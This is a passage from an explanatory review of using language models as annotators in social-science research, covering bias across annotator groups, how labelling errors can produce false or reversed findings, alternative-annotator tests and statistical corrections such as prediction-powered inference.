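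Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three models with individual annotators on four datasets. The models did not consistently favour any group of annotators. At most, a model was about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another. The level of human disagreement about a text predicted whether a model would agree with an annotator far better than the annotator's background did.

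The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used the same offensiveness and politeness ratings, and on these, Brown and colleagues also found that the models tended to agree more with white annotators. Their opposite result came from a toxicity dataset rated by volunteers, where the models agreed more with non-white annotators. They also combined all non-white annotators into one group, which could hide differences between them. The gaps usually seem small and seem to depend on the task and the annotators, so a good result on one dataset does not show that a model will represent every group equally well on another.

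Researchers sometimes try to correct the imbalance between groups by telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this often backfired. With instruction-trained models, it moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. Giving the model a profile that combined two attributes made the effect on offensiveness ratings worse.

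### Less varied answers

A model can also match a group's average rating while missing the range of opinion within it. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of an angry comment about laws restricting what women may do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to answer as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the two highest ratings.

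Texts that divide people tend to divide models too, as Nakamura and colleagues found, but models may still disagree with one another less than people do. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of samples, and cites earlier findings that people disagree more than models on such tasks. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that models' free-text survey answers were also more alike and more positive than human answers from before ChatGPT, particularly about social groups. In the drone survey, suspected AI answers resembled one another more than human answers did, even though they typically mentioned four themes and human answers only one.

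Using many different models doesn't help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label items that many people had already labelled, then measured how closely the models' spread of labels matched the human spread. They expressed the result as the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would match the human spread equally well.

To see how the measure works, take an item that people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels. The labels of m random people miss that split by an expected squared error of

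(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m = 0.54 / m

If all 32 models choose the most popular label, their squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so together they are worth 0.54 / 0.26, or about two people. The real panel did only a little better, and was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on three tasks. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

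The choice of models matters more than their number. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones brought the spread of labels closer to the spread among human raters. It also made the majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

Training models to reason can make them worse at predicting how human raters will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people's labels would divide on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On the most contested texts, models trained on problems with a single checkable answer did better than comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. This may be because such training rewards settling on one answer. Asking ordinary models to think step by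 step usually improved their predictions.

How a researcher asks the model made an even larger difference. In 98% of comparisons on the contested texts, asking a model directly what percentage of people would choose a label worked better than running it ten times and counting its answers. Repeated runs mostly show how uncertain the model is about its own answer, and that uncertainty can be low even when human readers are evenly split.

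## Effects of model labels on research findings

Researchers usually label texts to answer a further question, such as whether one party's manifestos mention crime more often than another's. A model can agree with human coders on most texts and still lead to a different answer. To test for this, researchers take a finished study, replace only the human labels with a model's, and repeat the original statistical analysis, so any change in the conclusion comes from the labels.

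### A false difference between two groups

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to study whether supporters of two parties, A and B, complain about the economy equally often online. Half the posts in each group contain a complaint, but B's supporters use more sarcasm, so the model misses more of their complaints.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that contain a complaint | 50% | 50% |
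| Complaints that the model finds (recall) | 95% | 85% |
| Other posts that it wrongly labels as complaints | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Posts that it labels as complaints | 50% | 45% |

The last row follows from the three at the top:

labelled share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

For group B this is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45. The model labels 92.5% of all posts correctly, yet its labels show a gap of five percentage points between the groups when there is none.

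With 500 posts per group, a gap of this size is not statistically significant. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, is 0.11, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. With 5,000 posts per group, the p-value is below one in a million. A larger sample reduces sampling uncertainty but leaves the labelling error at five points, so the false result looks more certain.

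Cheap labels encourage researchers to use large samples, in which even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference. With 50,000 posts per group, a gap of about 0.6 points is significant, and a model would create a gap of that size if it found 91.3% of group A's complaints and 90% of group B's. A researcher who had experts label 1,000 posts and calculated recall separately for each group could probably detect the ten-point difference in recall in the table, but not a difference of 1.3 points.

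The errors in the table can also hide or reverse a real difference. If 56% of posts by B's supporters contained complaints, the model would find complaints in about 50% of each group's posts. If 53% did, it would find complaints more often in posts by A's supporters.

Errors do much less harm to a comparison when they are equally common in both groups. If the model found 90% of complaints in each group and wrongly labelled 5% of the other posts, its accuracy would again be 92.5%, but now

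measured gap = true gap × (recall − false positive rate) = true gap × 0.85

A true gap of ten points would shrink to 8.5, and a true gap of zero would stay at zero. A larger sample makes the smaller gap easier to detect.

Fang and colleagues call errors random if they vary unpredictably from text to text, and systematic if they consistently distort the labels, for example because a model does worse on certain topics, writing styles or demographic groups. Systematic errors bias a comparison when they depend on something the study compares. A model that scores every essay one point too high gets the average wrong, but it still gets the difference between two classes of students right.

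Such errors can arise when a model defines a concept differently from the dataset. Researchers at Caltech asked models to explain concepts such as toxicity in their own words. Models labelled more accurately when their explanations were close to the dataset's official definition, and prompting did not reliably fix their mistakes. If a model's definition of toxicity leaves out sarcasm, it will undercount toxic posts most in whichever group is most sarcastic.

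*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" when its errors are related to the variables under study. When a study compares shares between two equally large groups, these errors can create a false gap of at most ten points. This happens if all the errors fall in one group and in the same direction, since 5% of all texts is 10% of that group. The false gap can be much larger if one group is small. If a group supplied only a tenth of the texts, an overall error rate of 5% could mean that half of its labels were wrong.

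### Accuracy in a simulated drug study

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this problem with 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic makes a side effect such as a rash more likely. An annotator has to find the side effects in doctors' notes. The true effect is a coefficient of 1.0 in a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, meaning the drug multiplies the odds of a side effect by 2.7.

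| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% with the new drug, 30% with the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The least accurate annotator's labels give the estimate of the drug's risk that is closest to the truth, though only slightly closer than the third annotator's. The second annotator's labels make the drug look much safer than it is, and the third's make it look more dangerous. A researcher choosing between those two by accuracy would have no reason to expect their errors to be in opposite directions.

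Yang and Wang chose these error rates as an illustration, so the simulation doesn't measure how often real models err this way. They also tested whether models with similar accuracy make the same mistakes on two sets of difficult exam questions. On the larger set, models that each got more than 60% right disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Models with similar scores are therefore not interchangeable, although some of the disagreements are between two wrong answers, since the questions are multiple choice.

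### Pupils' essays and Russian television

Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies with eight open models. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in the first two grades of 30 American elementary schools. The programme taught knowledge and vocabulary in science and social studies, and trained graders scored the pupils' argumentative essays for claims, evidence and conclusions. Based on the graders' scores, the programme had an effect size (a standardised difference between the groups) of 0.44 on social studies essays.

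The effect was also positive and significant with labels from each of the eight models, so the main conclusion held. But the estimate ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. A school district comparing this programme with a cheaper one could easily make a different choice depending on the model used. On science essays, the estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 across models.

Agreement with the graders did not predict which model's scores would give an effect closest to the one found with the graders' scores. GPT-oss-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but gave a fairly modest effect. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest effect of the eight models. If the models had differed from the graders only by random error, we would expect the model with the highest correlation to reduce the effect least.

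The second study was about how Russia's largest state television network reports economic news. Its original analysis used crowd workers' labels and found that the network was about 24 percentage points more likely to link Russian officials to good news than to bad. Labels from GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B also produced a positive, significant difference. With labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, the sign reversed, and the network appeared more likely to link officials to bad news than to good.

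Gemma had come closest to the human result in the literacy trial, so a model's success in one study is a poor guide to its success in the next. The television task was also much less clearly defined. Gemma and GPT-oss-120B disagreed on 50% of the news items, about the rate expected by chance on a yes-or-no question. It is open to interpretation whether a report "attributes" good news to an official it merely mentions, and the models seem to have interpreted this differently.

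Yang and Wang recommend repeating an analysis with several strong models. This would have exposed the problem in the television study. In the literacy trial, it would have produced estimates ranging from 0.19 to 0.35, a range that does not include the graders' estimate.

Yang (2025) had already reported similar results from a larger project that used 15 models to relabel data from 14 political science papers. The new estimates varied widely and often altered the original conclusions. However, some of the original labels came from trained classifiers, so a changed conclusion in those cases may mean that the original labels were worse than the new ones.

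### Wrong conclusions in 2,361 comparisons

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is across 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. They ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task and collected 13 million labels.

They then formed 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how often a label occurred in two groups of texts. One asked whether Conservative manifestos contained more economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones. About half of the hypotheses used information that came with the dataset, such as an author's sex. The others split texts by keyword, for example into tweets with and without the word "Trump". For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of model labels, and counted four kinds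 of error:

- A Type I error is a significant difference with the model's labels but not with the human labels.
- A Type II error is the opposite, a difference that is significant only with the human labels.
- In a Type S error (S for sign), both differences are significant but point in opposite directions.
- A Type M error (M for magnitude) is a significant difference in the right direction but of the wrong size.

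The table shows the results for the best model, a medium-sized one, a very small one, and labels assigned at random.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, when human labels show no difference | 26.3% | 29.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Type II, when human labels show a difference | 31.7% | 37.0% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Type S, when human labels show a difference | 4.3% | 6.9% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
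| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 36.6% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| Average error in size (Type M) | 41% | 48% | 77% | – |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show no difference and one for hypotheses where they do. For GPT-4o, these rates are 26.3% and 36.0%, and the second includes both missed and reversed differences. This measure gives the headline result that the best models lead to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and small models in half. Labels from the smallest models were hardly better than random ones by this measure.

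Larger models missed and reversed far fewer differences than smaller ones, but their false positive rate was about the same. Random labels produced the fewest false positives because they contain no pattern that a regression could detect. Baumann and colleagues also added random mistakes to labels until their F1 matched a model's. On several tasks, the models' own labels led to more wrong conclusions than the labels with random mistakes. This is the study's best evidence that systematic errors caused some of the wrong conclusions.

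Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was usually wrong. Only 2.7% of the correctly identified differences were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

### What predicted the errors

High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task about pupils' essays, a model's labels had an F1 of 93% but led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. In another, on the relevance of tweets, labels with an F1 of 96% still carried a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. Across tasks, this risk ranged from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on ideology, factual accuracy and policy frames.

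Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to see which factors best predicted a wrong conclusion. It explained only 15.4% of the variation, so most errors remained unpredictable. The table breaks down that 15.4% by factor.

| Factor | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the human labels showed a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance of the result from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
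| F1 | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Prompt with or without examples | 0.1% |
| Detailed or brief prompt | 0.01% |

The most important factor is of little use in practice, because a researcher with only model labels doesn't know what the human labels would show. Prompts may also matter more than their low figures suggest, because a better prompt can raise F1, and the improvement is then attributed to F1 in the regression.

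Results near the significance threshold were especially unreliable. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, model labels produced a "false positive" almost 70% of the time. But the risk remained substantial far from the threshold, so even a very small p-value does not rule out a false finding. In the worked case, comparing the two groups of supporters gives a p-value below one in a million, although there is no real difference between them.

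Human agreement on a task did not predict the risk either, but this finding is weak. Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so most of the tasks they could compare had an alpha of exactly 1. With so little variation in agreement, a relationship would have been hard to detect.

### Choosing labels to get a result

The title *Large Language Model Hacking* refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher can do the same by trying different models and prompts to label the data. In the paper, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

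These figures include models too weak for a careful researcher to choose. With only the seven best models, a researcher could produce a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide a real difference for 68.1%. Seven models with at least five prompts each give at least 35 chances to find the desired result. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 83% of the time, so a high figure is not surprising in itself, but it does show how easy it would be to search for a desired result.

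Trying many prompts would also be cheap. At $11 to label 100,000 texts with GPT-6 Luna, trying twenty prompts costs $220. Researchers can manipulate human coders too, through selective recruitment or leading instructions, but Baumann and colleagues point out that this is slow and expensive. When a paper reports a single prompt, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried others. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

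### When the human labels are wrong

Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as free of error, which they admit is a limitation. They removed texts that the human labellers disagreed on, but more than ten of the tasks had only one label per text, so disagreements could not be found there. If these datasets contain as many errors as the ones Nahum and colleagues rechecked, some of the conclusions counted as wrong may be right.

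Models may even outperform human annotators on some tasks. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) report that models can locate parties' policy positions better than experts. *AI and Research Methods* observes that such results make human labels a less secure standard. When the texts are ambiguous, the bounds that Nakamura and colleagues propose would describe the result better than a single estimate from either a model or a human.

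This objection weakens the 31% figure, but it does not explain why models contradict one another. In the television study, the models' labels conflicted on whether officials get more credit than blame or the reverse, and both results cannot be true under the same definition. Whatever the crowd workers thought, at least one of the models is wrong or the definition is too vague to support any conclusion. The same argument applies to most of Baumann and colleagues' hypotheses. In at least 93% of the cases where the human labels showed no difference, some combinations of model and prompt produced a significant one and others did not.

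The significance threshold can also turn a tiny difference into a wrong conclusion. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and model labels give 0.04, Baumann and colleagues count the model-based conclusion as wrong, although the two results are almost identical. Even when they used correct labels, but only 1,000 of the human ones, the risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20%, because a smaller sample gives a less certain result. The keyword comparisons also may not be ones that a social scientist would make. The 31% is therefore a poor estimate of how many published findings based on model labels are false. Reversed signs are harder to dismiss because both results must be significant. With the best models, they occurred for 4% to 5% of real differences.

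### The argument that errors rarely matter

Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, argue that labelling errors are "rarely going to overturn conclusions". They consider studies in which the label is the possible cause and the outcome comes from another source. For example, a researcher might label manifestos as populist or not, then compare the parties' results. If half of the manifestos are populist and the errors are random,

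estimated effect = true effect × (1 − 2 × error rate)

An error rate of 10% shrinks the estimated effect to 80% of its true size, and one of 20% shrinks it to 60%, but the estimate keeps the right sign.

Bisbee and Spirling tested their argument on Törnberg's task of guessing politicians' parties from their messages, using 14 versions of OpenAI's models. Error rates varied little between models and were about the same for both parties, as the argument requires. A second task, labelling offensive posts, fitted the argument less well because the models missed more than a third of the offensive posts but wrongly flagged only around 15% of the others. Bisbee and Spirling acknowledge that such uneven errors can make a standard correction fail or inflate the effect. They also note that errors in the party data were related to some other outcomes, such as how often senators tweeted about Covid-19.

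Bisbee and Spirling's conclusion therefore holds when errors are unrelated to the rest of the study, but Baumann and colleagues' results suggest that the errors are often related to it. The two papers agree that the most common harm is a weakened or missed effect. However, when there is no real difference, purely random errors should produce false positives only about 5% of the time, and the models' rates were 26% to 33%. Some of these false positives may be real differences that the human labels narrowly missed, so the excess may not all be bias. Even Bisbee and Spirling, who think the danger is usually small, want researchers to use a sample of trusted labels to check whether the model's errors are related to their variables.

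### Results with stronger models

The best models Baumann and colleagues used were GPT-4o and open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters, all now far behind the leading models. They also limited each model's answers to 20 tokens, which left no room for step-by-step reasoning. Yang and Wang's study is from 2026, but it used only open-weight models.

Newer models probably miss fewer real effects, since the best of them matched attentive coders in the replications by Nakamura and colleagues. However, those replications mainly measured agreement on individual texts, and the literacy trial shows that agreement can be a poor predictor of how accurate the final estimate is. In Baumann and colleagues' results, moving from the 1-billion to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut the overall risk by almost 14 points, but moving from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only five, and false positives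 hardly fell at all.

Higher accuracy limits how large a false difference can be. A model that mislabels 1% of texts can create a gap of at most two percentage points between equally large groups. A gap of two points is too small to matter for many questions, but it would be highly statistically significant with 50,000 texts in each group. Researchers with very large collections should therefore check whether a difference is larger than their model's errors could produce, as well as whether it is statistically significant.

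## Statistical tests for replacement and the human labels still needed

Researchers who label texts with a model can use a few hundred human labels to test whether the model does about as well as a person, or to correct a result based on its labels. Statisticians have methods for both, and have worked out how many human labels a correction can save.

### The alternative annotator test

A kappa or an F1 does not tell a researcher how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. At least three people label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the model labels them too. The researcher then follows these steps:

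1. Set one person's labels aside.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
3. Count the items on which the person was closer to the others, and those on which the model was closer. The rest are ties.
4. Subtract the model's count from the person's and divide by the number of items. This is the person's lead.
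5. Test whether the lead is below a chosen margin. If it is, with statistical significance, the model wins against this person.
6. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin allows for the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that on 100 items an expert is closer to the other annotators on 20, the model is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. The expert's lead is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. The model wins because this lead is significantly below 0.2 (p = 0.007). If the same person were a crowd worker, the model would not win, because the lead is not significantly below 0.1 (p = 0.20).

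The test therefore makes it easier to replace an expert than an equally good crowd worker. That may make financial sense, but a model can win against an expert who is clearly better. With 1,000 items and a similar share of ties, an expert's lead of 0.08 would be significantly above zero but still far below the margin.

Calderon and colleagues ran six models on ten datasets. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the five datasets with categorical labels, when the prompt included no labelled examples.

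| Task | Annotators | Two people agree | GPT-4o agrees with the majority | Share of people GPT-4o beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words (16 types) | 8 crowd workers | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Emotional support in chatbot answers to queer young people | 4 experts | 69% | 63% | 75% |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-bench) | 3 experts | 66% | 68% | 0% |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 79% | 80% | 100% |
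| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 86% | 90% | 90% |

GPT-4o passed on four of the five. On word relations, it passed although it matched the majority only 38% of the time, because the crowd workers hardly agreed with one another either. On MT-bench, it did not beat any of the human annotators, although it agreed with people about as often as they agreed among themselves. The small number of labels is probably one reason. Each person had labelled about 82 comparisons, and most comparisons had only two human labels, which left a single other person to compare with. A failed test can mean that the model is worse than people or that the researcher has too few labels to tell.

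Results also varied between labels within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed the test for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

### A test for scattered annotators

Calderon and colleagues' test tracks individual annotators across a dataset, so it suits a small panel that labels every item. Crowd workers often label only a few items, and many public datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, for such data. Eleven of the 20 datasets they used did not meet the requirements of earlier tests.

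AltRA-Test measures what happens to agreement when a model takes one seat on a panel. A program draws a random set of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates alpha again. It does this 300 times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

alpha with the model + margin > alpha with people only

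where the margin is 0.1 × (1 − alpha with people only). If people agree at an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and at 0.90 it is only 0.01. The model therefore has less room for error on tasks where people agree closely. Since it takes part in two of the panel's three pairs, a margin of 0.04 lets its own agreement with people fall about 0.06 below their agreement with one another.

In simulations with known correct labels, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. One of the real datasets, a set of small photographs, also has correct labels. On that dataset, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations. These results are good evidence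 that the test works when items have correct answers.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, sound and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 pairs of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95, or 47%. The higher figure somewhat overstates performance because each model got several attempts on the same items. With the best single technique, a majority vote over three kinds of prompt, models passed in 83 pairs.

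The overall rate also depends on the choice of models, and 11 of the 18 were small open ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one of its prompts, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. The task mattered even more. With the step-by-step prompt, every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but there were four other datasets on which no model passed. On one of these, about loneliness, the human raters had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one person with the best model lowered it to 0.61. That implies an alpha of only about 0.47 between the model and a single person.

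### What a pass leaves open

Both tests compare a model with the particular people who labelled the data. If those people barely agree with each other, almost any model can pass. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when alpha, a measure of agreement, fell below 0.1 among the human labellers. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their datasets, mostly about which generated image, video or voice people prefer, were well below that, so passing on them is little evidence that a model can replace a human rater.

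Passing the test also supports replacing only one member of the panel. In the earlier example of three people who are each right 80% of the time, replacing their majority vote with one model that is also right 80% of the time would lower accuracy by nearly ten percentage points.

On subjective tasks, a model can pass by matching the larger group of annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the majority label. Omar and colleagues offer two variants of AltRA-Test for researchers who want to preserve different views. One runs the test separately within each group of annotators, and the other fails a model whose labels are more uniform than people's.

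Finally, neither test checks whether errors are related to the research question. The model described earlier was right 92.5% of the time overall, but it missed more complaints about the economy from one party's supporters than from the other's. If each human annotator were right 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly over both groups, the model would very probably pass, even though its labels would show a false gap of five points between the parties.

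### Correcting the model's average

A researcher who wants to know how often a category occurs can remove this kind of bias without finding its cause. Count a positive label as 1 and a negative one as 0. If people had labelled every text, it would be true by simple arithmetic that

true share = average model label + average of (human label − model label)

The researcher has model labels for every text, so the first average is known. The second requires human labels, but a random validation sample is enough to estimate it. The estimate is therefore

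estimate = model's average over all texts + average human-minus-model gap in the sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had proposed an equivalent method in 2018 for automatic measures of text quality. Those measures were then so weak that the method saved only about a tenth of the human labels.

Suppose a model labels 20,000 texts and calls 50.4% of them positive. In a random sample of 200, people mark 106 positive (53%) and the model marks 108 (54%). The model's figure is 1 point too high in the sample, so subtracting 1 point from 50.4% gives a corrected estimate of 49.4%.

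To see how precise such an estimate is, suppose that the true share is 50% and that the model wrongly marks 5% of all texts positive and another 5% negative. A yes-or-no label that splits evenly has a variance of 0.25. The gap between the human and the model label is 1 for 5% of texts, −1 for another 5% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.10. The standard errors are

200 human labels alone: √(0.25 / 200) = 0.035

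with 20,000 model labels: √(0.25 / 20,000 + 0.10 / 200) = 0.023

Without the model, the researcher would need about 490 human labels for the same precision. Expert labels cost 50 cents each in the earlier budget, so the model saves $145. The saving matters more when the labels come from physicians or lawyers.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. An unlimited supply of model labels would only lower the standard error from 0.0226 to 0.0224. The human labels also make it possible to correct a one-sided bias in the model. If the model wrongly marked 8% of all texts negative and 2% positive, its average would be 44%, but the sample would show an average gap of about six points, which can be added back. The standard error would hardly change.

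A bad model can make the estimate worse than human labels alone. In this example, that happens once it mislabels more than a quarter of the texts. The usual remedy is to give the model less weight:

estimate = human average in the sample + w × (model's average over all texts − model's average in the sample)

If the sample contains too many texts that the model labels positive, the human average is probably too high as well, and the second term lowers it. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that with the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In the worked example, the best weight is 0.79, and the 200 human labels then give the same precision as about 546 would without the model.

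All of this depends on a random validation sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of having experts rate whatever items are convenient, then relying on the model alone if agreement passes a threshold. The gap between model and expert ratings may be different on the remaining items, and no formula can correct for this.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts prediction-powered inference with an older approach that models the errors themselves. The researcher estimates the model's recall and false positive rate from the human sample, then solves for the true share:

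true share = (labelled share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the worked example, this is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.50. The formula becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because small errors in either then cause large errors in the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge can give more precise results than the same number of human labels alone, but only under some conditions.

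### Corrections for comparisons and regressions

Social scientists usually want to know more than a single share, for example whether a label is related to party, income or time. Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning (2023) extends the correction to regressions by adjusting the label of each text:

adjusted label = model label + (human label − model label) / probability of human review

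Texts that no person reviewed keep the model's label. If people review a random 1% of texts and correct one text's label from 0 to 1, its adjusted label is 0 + 1 / 0.01 = 100. The correction is divided by 0.01 because each reviewed text stands in for 100 texts, and this gives the adjusted labels the right average. The researcher then runs the regression on them. In the full method, a program also learns from the human labels to improve the model's labels before the adjustment. Even if this step works poorly, the adjusted labels still have the right average, because the researcher chose the probabilities of review and so knows them exactly.

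In the party example, this removes the false gap. In the reviewed posts written by the second party's supporters, the model's labels would be about five points too low on average, and the adjustment would bring the group back to 50%.

The drawback is a larger standard error. Suppose there are 50,000 posts per group and experts review 500 in each. The table gives the standard error of the difference between the groups and the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant.

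| Labels used | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Model labels, corrected | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 3.2 points | 6.2 points |

The first row is misleading because it treats the model's labels as correct. The corrected analysis is less certain but unbiased, and it is nearly twice as precise as an analysis of the human labels alone.

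Gligorić and colleagues proposed confidence-driven inference in 2024 to get more from each human label by choosing which texts people review. The model outputs its confidence in each label, and people review a larger share of the low-confidence texts. Dividing by the probability of review, as above, keeps these texts from counting too much.

How many human labels this saves depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of texts overall, with an error rate of 2% on the four fifths of texts where it is confident and 42% on the rest. With the best allocation of human reviews, the correction needs about 41% fewer human labels. Confidence often predicts errors less well than this. In the replication by Pangakis and colleagues, choosing texts by whether GPT-4's repeated runs agreed would have saved only about 4% of the human labels.

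### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels on the hypotheses they had used to measure wrong conclusions. Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference both cut false positives to about the intended rate, as designed, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

With only 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was surprisingly low, at around 10%. When researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction, the rate was 30% to 40%, regardless of how many model labels they used. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend using only human labels when a false discovery would do the most harm. They suggest using model labels with corrections when missing a real effect would be worse, or when human labelling is infeasible.

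The missed effects do not show that the corrections are faulty. In the party example, the corrected analysis would usually miss a real gap of two points because 1,000 expert labels are too few to establish it. An uncorrected analysis would report that gap as significant, unless the model's bias happened to cancel it, but it would report the false gap of five points just as readily. Much of the apparent power of uncorrected labels reflects this failure to separate real gaps from bias.

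With the best weight, a correction should also miss no more effects than an analysis of the same human labels alone. But the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same small sample and may get it wrong. A correction is therefore risky with 100 human labels, but probably the better choice with 1,000 and a fairly accurate model.

### The factor-of-two limit

The more accurate the model, the more useful each human label is. But Dorner and colleagues prove that a model judge cannot nearly eliminate the need for human ratings when the AI system it evaluates is at least as good as the judge, as new models often are.

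Suppose a chatbot answers a share *b* of questions correctly, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong, with a share *a* of its verdicts correct. If *a* is at least one half but no higher than *b*, no method of correcting for the judge's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

The proof has two parts. A classical theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, limits how precise any unbiased estimate can be. Dorner and colleagues use it to show that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight. With unlimited verdicts, that method makes each human label worth

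1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. The quantity 1 − r² is the share of the variance in the true scores that remains once the verdicts are known.

The other part shows that this share is at least one half. A condensed version for yes-or-no verdicts goes as follows:

1. The variance of the true scores is b(1 − b).
2. Someone who sees only the verdicts can guess which answers are right by following the judge, with an error rate of 1 − a, or by assuming that every answer is right, with an error rate of 1 − b. Since *a* is no higher than *b*, the verdicts offer no way to do better than 1 − b.
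3. Take all answers with the same verdict, and let g be the share with the less common outcome, right or wrong. Their variance is g(1 − g), which is at least g/2 because g is at most one half.
4. Averaged over both verdicts, g is the lowest possible error rate, 1 − b. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
5. Dividing this by the variance in step 1 gives 1 − r² ≥ 1 / (2b), so each human label is worth at most 2b labels.

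Only a nearly perfect chatbot could therefore reach the maximum factor of two. For one that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6.

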